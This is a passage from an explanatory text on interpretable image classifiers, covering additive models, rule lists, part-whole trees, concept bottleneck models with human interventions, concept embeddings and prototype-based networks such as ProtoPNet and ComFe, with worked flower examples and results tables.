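Here *b* is a constant, and each *s* is a function that the model learns from data. In a neural additive model, each function is a small neural network with one input and one output, so a person can plot it as a curve and doesn't need to read its weights. Suppose the leaf curve rises and then falls, so that a score of 0.8 contributes only 0.1. If the other contributions stay the same, the tulip's total becomes −0.2 and its probability 0.45. The engineer can see in the plot which part of the curve caused the change.

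### Rules over learned scores

Rules give shorter reasons. The tulip fails because its disk score is not above 0.5, and its leaves are irrelevant because the rule does not mention them. Tull and colleagues reproduce a rule-based model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years of leaving prison. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, else if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, else if the person has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. This format is called a decision list. The conditions are checked in order, so the condition about more than three prior offences applies only to people whom the earlier conditions did not cover.

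A rule about photos depends on learned scores instead of ages and prior offences, and applying a threshold to a score discards most of its information. With a threshold of 0.5, disk scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same, but 0.49 and 0.51 can lead to opposite answers. Thresholds also make training harder, because a small change in a weight usually does not move a score across a threshold, so the error stays the same. Engineers can train the detectors separately on labelled examples, or use a smooth substitute for the rule during training.

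Exceptions make rules longer. To accept the tulip, an engineer could add "or petal and leaf both above 0.5". The new rule would also accept the rose petals on their pile of leaves, so the engineer would need a stem detector and a third condition.

### Part-whole trees

A part-whole tree builds the answer in stages. In the example, petals and a disk form a flower head, and a flower head and leaves form a flower:

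head = petal × disk

flower = 0.8 × head + 0.2 × leaf

An engineer can trace the error down the tree. The flower score is low, at 0.30, because the head scores only 0.18, although the leaves score high. The head scores low because of the disk, since the petals also score high. The disk detector was right about the photo, so the mistake is in the definition of a flower head, which fits daisies but not tulips. Adding a second kind of head, petal × cup shape, and taking the higher of the two head scores would fix this. With a cup score of 0.9, the tulip's head would score 0.81 and the whole flower about the same.

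The flower head is a separate feature, so people can test it on labelled photos of flower heads and reuse it in another tree. The leaves can no longer determine the answer alone, as they did in the weighted sum, because they add at most 0.2.

Multiplying the scores of parts makes a tree strict. If a whole has ten parts that each score 0.9, their product is only 0.35, and one hidden part can bring it close to 0. Taking the lowest score instead avoids the gradual decline from multiplying many high scores, but one hidden part can still bring the result close to 0. A program can handle such cases more flexibly, for example by counting the visible parts.

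### When a part depends on its neighbours

The main difficulty for all these combiners is context. An orange on a tree looks much like the yellow centre of a daisy. Suppose a photo of the orange scores 0.1 for petals, 0.9 for the disk and 0.9 for leaves. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.9 − 2.5 = 0.4, a probability of 0.60, so the system classifies the orange as a flower. A round yellow shape is good evidence of a flower only when petals surround it, but a disk adds the same amount to the weighted sum with or without petals. Lowering the disk's weight would help with oranges but would also make daisies harder to recognise.

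An interaction term lets the effect of one feature depend on another. The engineer can replace 2 × disk with 2 × petal × disk:

score = 2 × petal + 2 × petal × disk + leaf − 2.5

| Photo | Petal, disk, leaf | Plain sum | With the interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange on a tree | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.40: flower | −1.22: not a flower |
| Tulip from the side | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50: flower | 0.46: flower |
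| Daisy | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.90: flower | 1.72: flower |

Some tasks require such a term. In the "exclusive or" problem, a hidden unit equal to the product of the two inputs makes a solution possible.

Interaction terms make the reasons harder to read. In the plain sum, raising the petal score by 0.1 always adds 0.2. With the interaction term, it adds 0.24 for the tulip and 0.38 for the daisy, so no single number describes how much petals count. The tulip also gets 0.36 from petals and disk together, and there is no obvious way to divide that between them. In an additive model, an interaction between two features has to be plotted as a surface instead of a curve, and one between three features no longer fits in an ordinary plot.

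The number of possible terms also grows quickly. Three features form 3 pairs, twenty form 190, and a thousand form 499,500. A thousand features also form more than 166 million groups of three. Gauderis and colleagues split a model's complexity into the complexity of describing its components and that of describing the wiring between them. Dividing a component into simpler ones reduces the first and increases the second. If the wiring diagram grows exponentially, a person can no longer work out how the parts combine, however simple each part is. Tull and colleagues argue that even a huge rule-based model is interpretable if every part has a meaning, though people may need software to trace its decisions. This kind of interpretability may be enough for an auditor checking one decision, but it does little to help an engineer predict what the model will do next.

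A part-whole tree limits the number of interactions between features. If a thousand features combine two at a time, the tree has only 999 joins. But somebody has to choose which features belong together, and a feature on one branch cannot change the meaning of a feature on another. Engineers can also build the context into a detector. A detector for "a disk surrounded by petals" would give the orange a low score, so the plain sum would work. But that detector has to recognise petals as well as disks, so part of the combination happens inside a network that nobody can read.

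### Which parts belong together

Interaction terms cannot capture every kind of context. If a photo shows loose rose petals beside a gold coin, the petal and disk scores might both be 0.9. Their product would be 0.81, as high as for a daisy, because the scores measure whether the photo contains petals and a disk, not whether they belong to the same object.

Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022), in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, address this problem with features that describe relations between objects. They illustrate the problem with a classic puzzle about telling eastbound trains from westbound ones. Two trains in the puzzle each have a short car and a closed car, so the feature "has a short car and has a closed car" is true of both, but only the eastbound one has a car that is both short and closed.

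Srinivasan and colleagues build such features with two operations. The first joins two features into one that requires both, and the second adds the condition that two objects mentioned in a feature are the same object. For example, joining "has a short car" and "has a closed car" gives a feature that is true of both trains. Requiring the short car and the closed car to be the same car makes the feature true of only the eastbound train. The researchers prove that these two operations can produce every complex feature in their chosen logical language from a set of simple ones. In the photo example, the same steps would turn "contains petals" and "contains a disk" into "contains an object with petals and a disk".

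Their Compositional Relational Machine is a neural network built from these features. Each node has a logical feature *f*, which is either 1 or 0 for a given example, and a numerical part like that of an ordinary neuron:

output = *f* × ReLU(weighted sum of the outputs of earlier nodes)

If a node's feature is false, the node outputs 0 whatever its weights are. Nodes that receive the original features output only 1 or 0. To explain an answer, the machine lists the feature at an output node and the simpler features it was built from, down to the original ones. For the eastbound train, the list starts with "has a car that is short and closed", followed by "has a short car" and "has a closed car".

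This explanation is less complete than the one a weighted sum provides, because it lists the conditions that were true but omits the weights that determined how much they mattered. The answer also depends on all the output nodes, whereas the researchers take the explanation only from the one they rank as most relevant. There are again too many combinations to build them all, so the machine samples them at random. People supply the basic relations, such as which cars are short. A system for photos would need detectors that identify which object each feature belongs to, which is harder than giving one petal score for the whole image.

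Gauderis and colleagues see some reason for optimism about the number of interactions. They cite a mathematical result that any efficiently computable function can be split into steps that each depend on only a few variables, with the number of steps growing at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A combiner therefore need not consider every possible group of features. But the result does not guarantee that the steps will mean anything to a person. A computer chip is built this way, from logic gates with a few inputs each, and nobody can understand a program by reading the gates that run it.

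## Concept bottlenecks: named features as the only route to the answer

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a layer of named concepts between the input and the answer. The first part of the network turns the input, *x*, into a value for each concept, *c*, and a combiner computes the answer, *y*, from those values alone. In a bottleneck version of the flower system, one large network would compute the scores for petals, disk and leaves from the photo, and a weighted sum of those three scores would give the answer.

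Two systems published in 2009 first predicted attributes chosen by people and then worked out the answer from those attributes. Kumar and colleagues' system recognised faces, and Lampert and colleagues' system identified animals. Attribute-based systems could recognise an animal that appeared in none of their training photos if they were given a list of its attributes. Networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to the idea with modern networks and gave it its current name. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

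### Two losses and three ways to train

Engineers can convert an ordinary image network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a second loss. Each training photo then needs a label for every concept as well as the right answer. A close-up of a daisy might have the labels petals 1, disk 1, leaves 0 and "flower". If *g* is the network that computes the concepts and *f* is the combiner, the two losses are

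task loss = error of *f*(*g*(*x*)) compared with *y*

concept loss = error of *g*(*x*) compared with *c*, added up over all the concepts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, the network learns to predict the concept labels, and the combiner separately learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two parts meet only after training, when the combiner has to work with the network's imperfect estimates for the first time. In sequential training, the network again learns first, but the combiner learns from the network's estimates. If the disk score is often wrong, the combiner can learn to give it less weight. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to lower

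task loss + λ × concept loss

The number λ sets how much the concept labels matter in training. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle-layer units have meaningless names. When λ is very large, the result resembles sequential training. At values in between, the task loss can make the petal unit track petals less closely if that improves the answers.

The experiments used two datasets. One had 36,369 knee X-rays, each with a grade from 0 to 3 for arthritis severity and ten concepts assessed by radiologists, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other, CUB, had 11,788 photos of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

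| Training | X-ray grade error (root mean square) | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (with probes) |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match it. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade, so the concepts should hold most of the information the grade depends on. On the birds, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, and the other two methods were more than 6 points behind. Probes fitted to the ordinary network got three times as many attributes wrong as the bottleneck models did, which suggests that it is easier to train concepts into a network than to recover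 them from one trained without them.

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, and they shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63 per cent of test images, against 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training, which made any one background less useful for predicting it.

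The bird model combined its concept values with a weighted sum. The X-ray model used a small three-layer network, so a radiologist could read the ten values but not see how the network turned them into the grade.

### Correcting one concept

An intervention sets a concept's value by hand and recomputes the answer. The photo of an orange on a tree, which the plain weighted sum classified as a flower, shows the steps:

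1. From scores of 0.1 for petals, 0.9 for the disk and 0.9 for leaves, the combiner gets a total of 0.4, so the answer is "flower".
2. A person looks at the photo, sees that the round shape is not the centre of a flower, and sets the disk to 0.
3. The combiner computes 0.2 + 0 + 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.4, and the answer becomes "not a flower".

The intervention changes only the model's value for the concept. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted arthritis grade.

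To measure the benefit, they simulated an expert by copying correct values from the dataset's labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours, and only when the photo showed that part of the bird. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. They corrected the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to identifying the species.

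The training method affects how well a model responds to corrected concepts. Independent training gave the best results once an expert had corrected every X-ray concept, because its combiner had learned from true values. The joint and sequential combiners had learned from estimates, which are distributed differently. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, correcting the X-ray concepts made the grades slightly worse, because the model's units no longer matched their names closely enough for true values to help.

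For the birds, the joint and sequential combiners received raw scores with no fixed range instead of probabilities, so the researchers could not mark "black wings" as present by entering a 1. Instead, they entered a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. When they rebuilt the joint model to use probabilities, interventions worked better, but the error without any intervention rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

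Koh and colleagues saw interventions as an advantage over probes, which can find a concept but offer no obvious way to change it. Laguna and colleagues have since developed a way to intervene using probes, described in slides from the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* course (2025). Their method searches for the smallest change to an ordinary network's activations that reverses a probe's reading, then runs the rest of the network on the changed activations. It works on a trained network, but nothing guarantees that the change affects only the concept the probe is meant to detect.

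### Corrections by real people

Real users do not have the correct labels, and they may not bother to intervene. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested this with 705 participants in two studies (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026). In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, either alone or with help from a model that was right about eight of them. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

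| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant in either study. But seeing the concepts did help people reject the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer.

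About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did, and the others mostly changed the ones that needed changing. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33 per cent of the wrong values and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Those who intervened at least once classified 86 per cent of the sparrows correctly, significantly better than people who saw only the answer, though by a narrow margin. They may have been more careful people, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the people who never intervened did not change the result of the email study. A more likely reason for the difference is that anyone can check whether a bird's chest has stripes, while people may disagree about whether an email applies time pressure.

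These gains are smaller than those in the simulations, where every correction was right. Corrections also help only if a person can judge the concept more reliably than the answer. Whether they can depends on what the concepts are and where they came from.

### Human labels and suggested concepts

Knab and colleagues separate two decisions that designers often make together: which concepts to use and what they mean, and how the model learns to detect them. In the first bottleneck models, people listed the concepts and labelled the examples. The bird photos alone needed more than a million labels, and many were unreliable. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photo of a species the same labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all of them received that label. This removed noise, but a bird photographed from behind could keep the label "striped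 chest", and the network then had to learn to predict stripes that the photo did not show. Bogani and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing photos that showed all six features and checking the labels by hand.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) automated both the choice of concepts and their labelling. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), the method uses GPT-3, a language model, to list features that describe each class. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, then scores how well each feature matches each training image, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand. A new layer learns to turn the activations of an existing network into concept values that follow CLIP's scores, and a weighted sum of those values produces the answer.

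The language model proposes its list without seeing the data. For a set of skin-lesion images, the suggestions included "warm to the touch", which no photo can show. A unit with that name can still learn something that helps predict the diagnosis, but a doctor cannot check or correct its value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested interventions on artificial images of robots. Most models became more accurate when the researchers corrected concepts from a list known to suit the task, but correcting automatically generated concepts could make models less accurate. A correction that fits a unit's name may not fit what the unit has learned.

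### Concepts from a trained network

A bottleneck can also use features that a network has already learned. DN-CBM, a 2024 design, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and uses the resulting features as the bottleneck, naming each one after the phrase closest to it in CLIP's representation. idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (November 2026) describes CFM, a newer design from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. CFM divides an image into small patches and names the features in each one separately, so people can also see where in the image the model found a concept.

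De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extended the approach to networks other than CLIP. Their Mechanistic CBM begins with a trained image classifier and a sparse autoencoder fitted to its activations. After removing entries that almost never activate, they ask GPT-4.1, which accepts images and text, to name each remaining entry from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not. Half of the second group look similar to the first, which encourages a specific name. GPT-4.1 may not use class names, since a concept called "robin" would give away the answer.

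De Santis and colleagues treat the resulting name as a guess and use the autoencoder only to suggest concepts, leaving its entries out of the final model. GPT-4.1 looks at up to about 1,000 images for each concept and marks whether the named feature is present. A new concept layer learns to predict those labels from the original network's activations, and a learned weighted sum of the concept values predicts the class. If an entry has a poor name, the new layer learns the name's meaning as GPT-4.1 applies it, not the entry's original behaviour. The design is therefore less vulnerable to the doubts about autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues raised, but the finished model approximates the original classifier and does not explain it.

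Comparing such models by accuracy alone is misleading. If the concept layer and the combiner both compute weighted sums, together they compute a single weighted sum of the network's activations. If there are about as many concepts as activations, the combiner can undo the concept layer and reproduce the original network's answers, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the "linearity problem" and find that it lets recent models bypass their bottleneck entirely. Limiting how many concepts take part in a decision makes the bypass harder.

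De Santis and colleagues measure this limit with the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. For one image and one class, they multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and sort the results from largest to smallest. They count how many it takes to reach 95 per cent of the total, then average the counts over all images and classes. In the weighted sum for the tulip, petals contributed 1.8, leaves 0.8 and the disk 0.4. The first two make up only 87 per cent of the total of 3.0, so the count is 3. An older measure counts the non-zero weights for each class, which limits the whole vocabulary. With three classes and five weights each, a model could use at most 15 concepts. Under NCC, a model can use hundreds of concepts as long as each decision depends mainly on a few.

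The table gives accuracy at an average of five contributing concepts. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to label images with concepts suggested by a language model. The original version checked for each concept only in images of the classes that concept was meant to describe, which revealed the class, so De Santis and colleagues changed it to check for every concept in every image.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) |
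|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly to run |
| Label-free model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, with the better of two CLIP networks | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

Mechanistic CBM loses 3 to 7 percentage points compared with the original network, and the label-free model loses 14 to 19. The comparison with DN-CBM is less direct because DN-CBM can use only CLIP, not the classifiers trained for each task. When De Santis and colleagues averaged the results over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, the label-free model rose to 71.1 per cent on the birds, 3 points below Mechanistic CBM. Using the network's own features therefore helps most when explanations have to be short.

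The new concepts also seem easier to learn. Given one bird photo with a concept and one without, Mechanistic CBM gave the concept a higher value in the first photo about 90 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for the modified VLG-CBM. However, each model was judged against its own automatic labels, so these figures measure consistency with labels that may be wrong. Several concepts for moles had doubtful names that referred to skin tone, probably because the images given to GPT-4.1 highlighted the skin around the mole.

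The short explanations can help people trace and correct errors. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, mainly because of a high value for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that value to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist could check the image for such nests, but nobody can tell why the concept layer detected them. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly 420 dollars for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

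### Vectors in place of single values

A short list of concepts may not contain enough information for the task, however well the model detects them. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built an artificial example in which the answer is whether the sum of two random numbers is positive, and the concepts are whether each number is positive. If the signs agree, they determine the answer. If they differ, the answer depends on which number is larger in magnitude, which the concepts do not include. The signs differ half the time, and the model can then only guess, so even a perfect combiner with perfect concepts would be right in only 75 per cent of cases.

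The easiest way to restore accuracy is to add unnamed units beside the named ones. But in tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, correcting the named concepts in such a model had little effect on its answers, because the combiner was getting most of its information from the unnamed units.

Their own remedy, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a list of numbers, or vector, instead of one value. From each photo, the network computes two vectors for a concept, *c*⁺ for "present" and *c*⁻ for "absent", and a probability *p* that the concept is present. The combiner receives the mixture

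*p* × *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) × *c*⁻

Suppose the tulip's two petal vectors are (1.0, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.2), and *p* is 0.9. The mixture is then (0.84, 0.38). If a person confirms the petals, they set *p* to 1, and the combiner receives (1.0, 0.4). Training randomly replaces each probability with the true label a quarter of the time to prepare the model for such changes.

In a test with photos of faces, the model had labels for only six of the eight attributes that determined the 256 classes, so perfect knowledge of those six would still leave four possible classes. The concept embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. The newer *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences, with concept embeddings scoring 1 to 4 points higher than the original bottleneck design on three datasets. They matched an ordinary network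 on the birds, at 73 per cent, but scored 81 per cent to the network's 89 on Pascal-Part, a set of photos with labelled object parts.

Concept embeddings make a decision considerably harder to read, because the combiner receives 1,792 numbers, 16 for each of 112 bird attributes, while a person sees only 112 probabilities. A concept embedding model can tell the tulip from the loose rose petals even when their scores are identical, because the network computes new vectors for each photo, but the numbers that differ have no description. Software can still calculate exactly how much a correction will change the total, but a person who knows only the probabilities cannot, because changing *p* from 0.1 to 1 may matter a great deal for one photo and hardly at all for another.

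Some of the evidence for the design also supports this concern. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "has white wings" form clusters by species, and that a simple model could use the vectors for 28 attributes to predict the other 84 with 94 per cent accuracy. They take this as a sign that the concepts are meaningful, but a vector named after white wings that also indicates the species is a case of leakage. Concept embedding models also tolerate a few wrong corrections better than the original design does, perhaps because even the wrong vector holds useful information about the answer. When Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, these models lost accuracy more slowly than any other design they tested, so the evidence for each answer must be spread over many concepts.

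Wider vectors do not always make up for a missing concept either. In the robot images of *Measuring What Matters*, the concept list left out foot shape. For robots with new types of feet, a probe trained on those robots could predict the shape from the vectors with 99 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on the familiar types was right only 30 to 90 per cent of the time. The combiner had also learned from familiar types, and even with every listed concept corrected, the model did no better than an ordinary network.

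### Choosing a rule from memory

In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) keep one value per concept and instead add capacity to the step that combines the concepts. Their Concept-based Memory Reasoner learns a list of logical rules and stores them in a memory that experts can read and edit. For each input, a neural network selects one rule, and the model applies it to the concepts. They report accuracy close to that of ordinary networks.

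The flower system might have two rules in its memory, "petals and disk" and "petals and leaves". If the network selects the second rule for the tulip, the answer is "flower". If it selects the first for the loose rose petals, the answer is "not a flower". Both answers are correct, although the two photos have the same concept scores. The person reading each decision sees a short and accurate rule, but the answers differ because an opaque network looked at each photo and chose a different rule.

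Choosing a rule can add much less information to the concepts than a set of vectors can. A choice between two rules adds at most one yes-or-no fact, and a choice among a thousand adds about ten. Because the list of rules is fixed, we can also prove things about the model without understanding the network that selects the rules. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), which describes a related model, gives the example of checking that whenever "black wings" is true, "white wings" and "pigeon" are both false. Software assumes that any one of the rules could be selected and looks for a case that breaks the requirement. For the flower system, it could prove that a photo without petals will never count as a flower, because both rules require petals, but it could not prove that the network will pick the right rule for a new photo of a tulip.

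## Parts stored as examples or as separately trained detectors

Most concept bottleneck models compute all their concepts in one shared network. Other designs represent each part separately. Some store each part as an example, usually a patch of a training photo, and look for similar patches in new photos. Others train a small network for each part.

### Recognition by components

Both designs resemble the theory of human vision in Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987). It proposes that people divide an object where its outline turns sharply inwards and match each piece to one of about 36 simple solids, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Biederman compared geons to phonemes, the roughly 44 speech sounds that make up all English words. As with phonemes, arrangement matters. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, while the same arc on top makes a pail.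 With repeats allowed, 36 geons form 8,436 different sets of three, each with many possible arrangements.

Biederman argued that two or three geons are enough for people to recognise most objects quickly, even from an unusual angle or behind an obstacle. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Support for Biederman's recognition-by-components theory*, illustrates this with an aeroplane made of nine geons, which is still recognisable when only four or even two remain. It also shows line drawings with pieces missing, which people recognised only when the joins between neighbouring parts remained.

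The theory covers objects with definite boundaries. Biederman expected people to identify sand or water mainly by texture and colour. Geons would also be little help in telling two sparrow species apart, since they have nearly the same shape. Most machine versions therefore learn their parts from photos.

Vicarious' *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017), a post by an AI company, describes a way to check whether an ordinary image network already keeps objects apart. Take a photo of an airliner and a coffee mug. One option is to erase the mug from the photo and then run the network. The other is to run the network on the whole photo and then erase all activations outside the airliner's region. If the network represents the airliner separately, the results should match. Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, the research paper behind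 the post, write this as

φ(*m* × *X*) = *p*(*m*) × φ(*X*)

Here *X* is the photo, *m* is a mask that keeps only the airliner, φ is the network up to some layer, and *p*(*m*) is the mask shrunk to the size of that layer. VGG, a widely used network, failed the test because its activations in the airliner's region changed as the mug moved closer.

Stone and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on the difference between the two sides of the equation. This improved recognition of 20 kinds of everyday object, but training took about 50 per cent longer and required an outline of each object. The method separates whole objects, such as the airliner and the mug, but does not give their parts, such as the airliner's wing, their own units or names.

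### Evidence from present and absent parts

Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, in *Classification-by-Components* (2019), built a network directly on Biederman's idea. It learns a set of components and, for each class, one of three roles for each component. To recognise a handwritten 1, the network might require a vertical bar, require the absence of curves, and ignore the small stroke at the bottom that only some people write. The roles are a matter of degree. If *d* is the probability that a component is present, *r*⁺ is how far the class requires it and *r*⁻ is how far the class requires its absence, the class gets

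score = sum of [*r*⁺ × *d* + *r*⁻ × (1 − *d*)] / sum of [*r*⁺ + *r*⁻]

Suppose the network detects the bar with probability 0.9 and a curve with probability 0.2. With both requirements at full strength, the score for 1 is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

The network recognised 99.3 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, but its components were mostly whole digits. When the researchers allowed it only nine components, it learned one for each of nine digits and recognised the remaining digit, 1, mainly by how little it resembled an 8. A version restricted to small patches learned strokes and arcs instead and was 97.3 per cent accurate.

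Another version had 5,000 components and was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It ranked the right class in its top five for 82.4 per cent of photos, about the same as AlexNet, a network from 2012. On average, each class strongly required the presence of about 5 components and the absence of 2,782. A person can look at five patches that suggest a dalmatian, but a list of 2,782 absent components is too long to be a useful reason.

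Five years later, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, found a flaw in the formula. Dividing every *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ for a class by 1,000 shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the score stays the same. A class can therefore score 1 even though the network treats almost every component as irrelevant to it. Their corrected version makes each class's component weights sum to 1.

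### How a prototype network reaches an answer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design that stores parts as examples. Their ProtoPNet identifies a bird's species by comparing patches of its photo with prototypes, which are patches from training photos:

1. A network turns the photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers that describes one area of the photo.
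2. The system measures the distance *d* between each cell's list and each prototype's list, and converts it into a similarity.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the photo.
4. It multiplies each of these similarities by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The original formula for the second step was

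similarity = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2. The score falls to 4.6 when *d*² is 0.01 and to 0.7 when *d*² is 1, so only very close matches count for much. Several later designs replaced this formula with simpler measures, but *Beyond L₂* (2026) describes the same last step for the whole family, a weighted sum of the similarities.

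In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for similarity to a stored woodpecker head and 4.4 for similarity to a stored wing. The system can show each stored part beside the part of the new photo it matched, and how much that match added to the total score.

ProtoPNet needs no labels for parts such as heads or wings. Training pulls patches of each species towards that species' ten prototypes and pushes patches of other species away. The system then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photo of the same species, so that people can look at it. A last stage adjusts the weights and brings those between a species and other species' prototypes close to zero, because the lack of a jay's wing is weak evidence that a bird is a woodpecker. Across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy on 200 bird species ranged from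 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary version of the network to 2.9 points above it.

The sum is easy to check, but it doesn't capture how the parts are arranged. The third step ignores where in the photo a match occurs, so the system can tell Biederman's cup from his pail only if the numbers in a single cell happen to reflect how the handle joins the cylinder. The prototypes also vary in quality. Chen and colleagues found that some represented background and removed them. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that prototypes often repeat one another.

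### COMiX: a vote among training photos

*COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weighted sum with a vote. It uses a B-cos network, whose layers act together as a single table of weights for each photo. The table shows exactly how much each pixel contributed to each feature.

To classify a photo, COMiX first finds the most similar training photo overall and takes its class as a provisional guess. It then selects the features that carry the most information about that class and, for each one, finds the training photos with the closest values. Each photo found this way counts as one vote for its class, and the majority decides. In one example, the votes for a photo of a Bombay cat came from seven photos of Bombay cats and one of a boxer dog. The system can highlight the pixels behind each match in both photos, which ProtoPNet cannot do exactly.

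COMiX classified 74.3 per cent of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 77.8 per cent for the B-cos network alone and 78.9 per cent for an ordinary network of the same type. On the bird species, its accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.

The evidence that COMiX highlights the important pixels is mixed. When Sivaprasad and colleagues added pixels to an image in order of stated importance, COMiX scored 0.74, against 0.49 for the best of six older methods. When they removed pixels in that order, the older methods did slightly better. The researchers also prove that two photos with the same explanation must get the same answer, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional guess, so it does not cover the Bombay cat, where one vote went to the boxer.

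### ComFe: prototypes at ImageNet scale

ProtoPNet and its successors adjust the whole underlying network for each task, which takes a lot of computation when the network and the list of classes are large. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2025) keeps an existing network, DINOv2, unchanged and trains only a new component on top of it. DINOv2 had already learned from a large collection of unlabelled photos to give similar patches similar activations.

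DINOv2 represents a photo as hundreds of patches. The new component summarises these as five regions, however many classes there are, and compares each region with a library of prototypes. The library holds three prototypes for each class, and as many background prototypes as class prototypes, for regions that help little in identifying the class. ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore need 6,000 prototypes, and each photo requires 30,000 comparisons.

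The comparisons give each patch a probability for each class, and the image's score for a class is the highest probability among its patches. A prototype with a similarity of 0.80 gets about 12 times the weight of one with 0.75, so a small difference in similarity has a large effect.

Mannix and colleagues trained the largest version of ComFe on the bird photos in half an hour on one processor, using 5 gigabytes of memory. ProtoPFormer, an earlier prototype design, needed 28 gigabytes with a network of the same size. The table compares ComFe with a single weighted sum, the usual way of adding a classifier to DINOv2.

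| DINOv2 network | ImageNet: weighted sum | ImageNet: ComFe | Birds: weighted sum | Birds: ComFe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| Medium | 84.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 88.3% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.7% | 90.5% | 89.2% |

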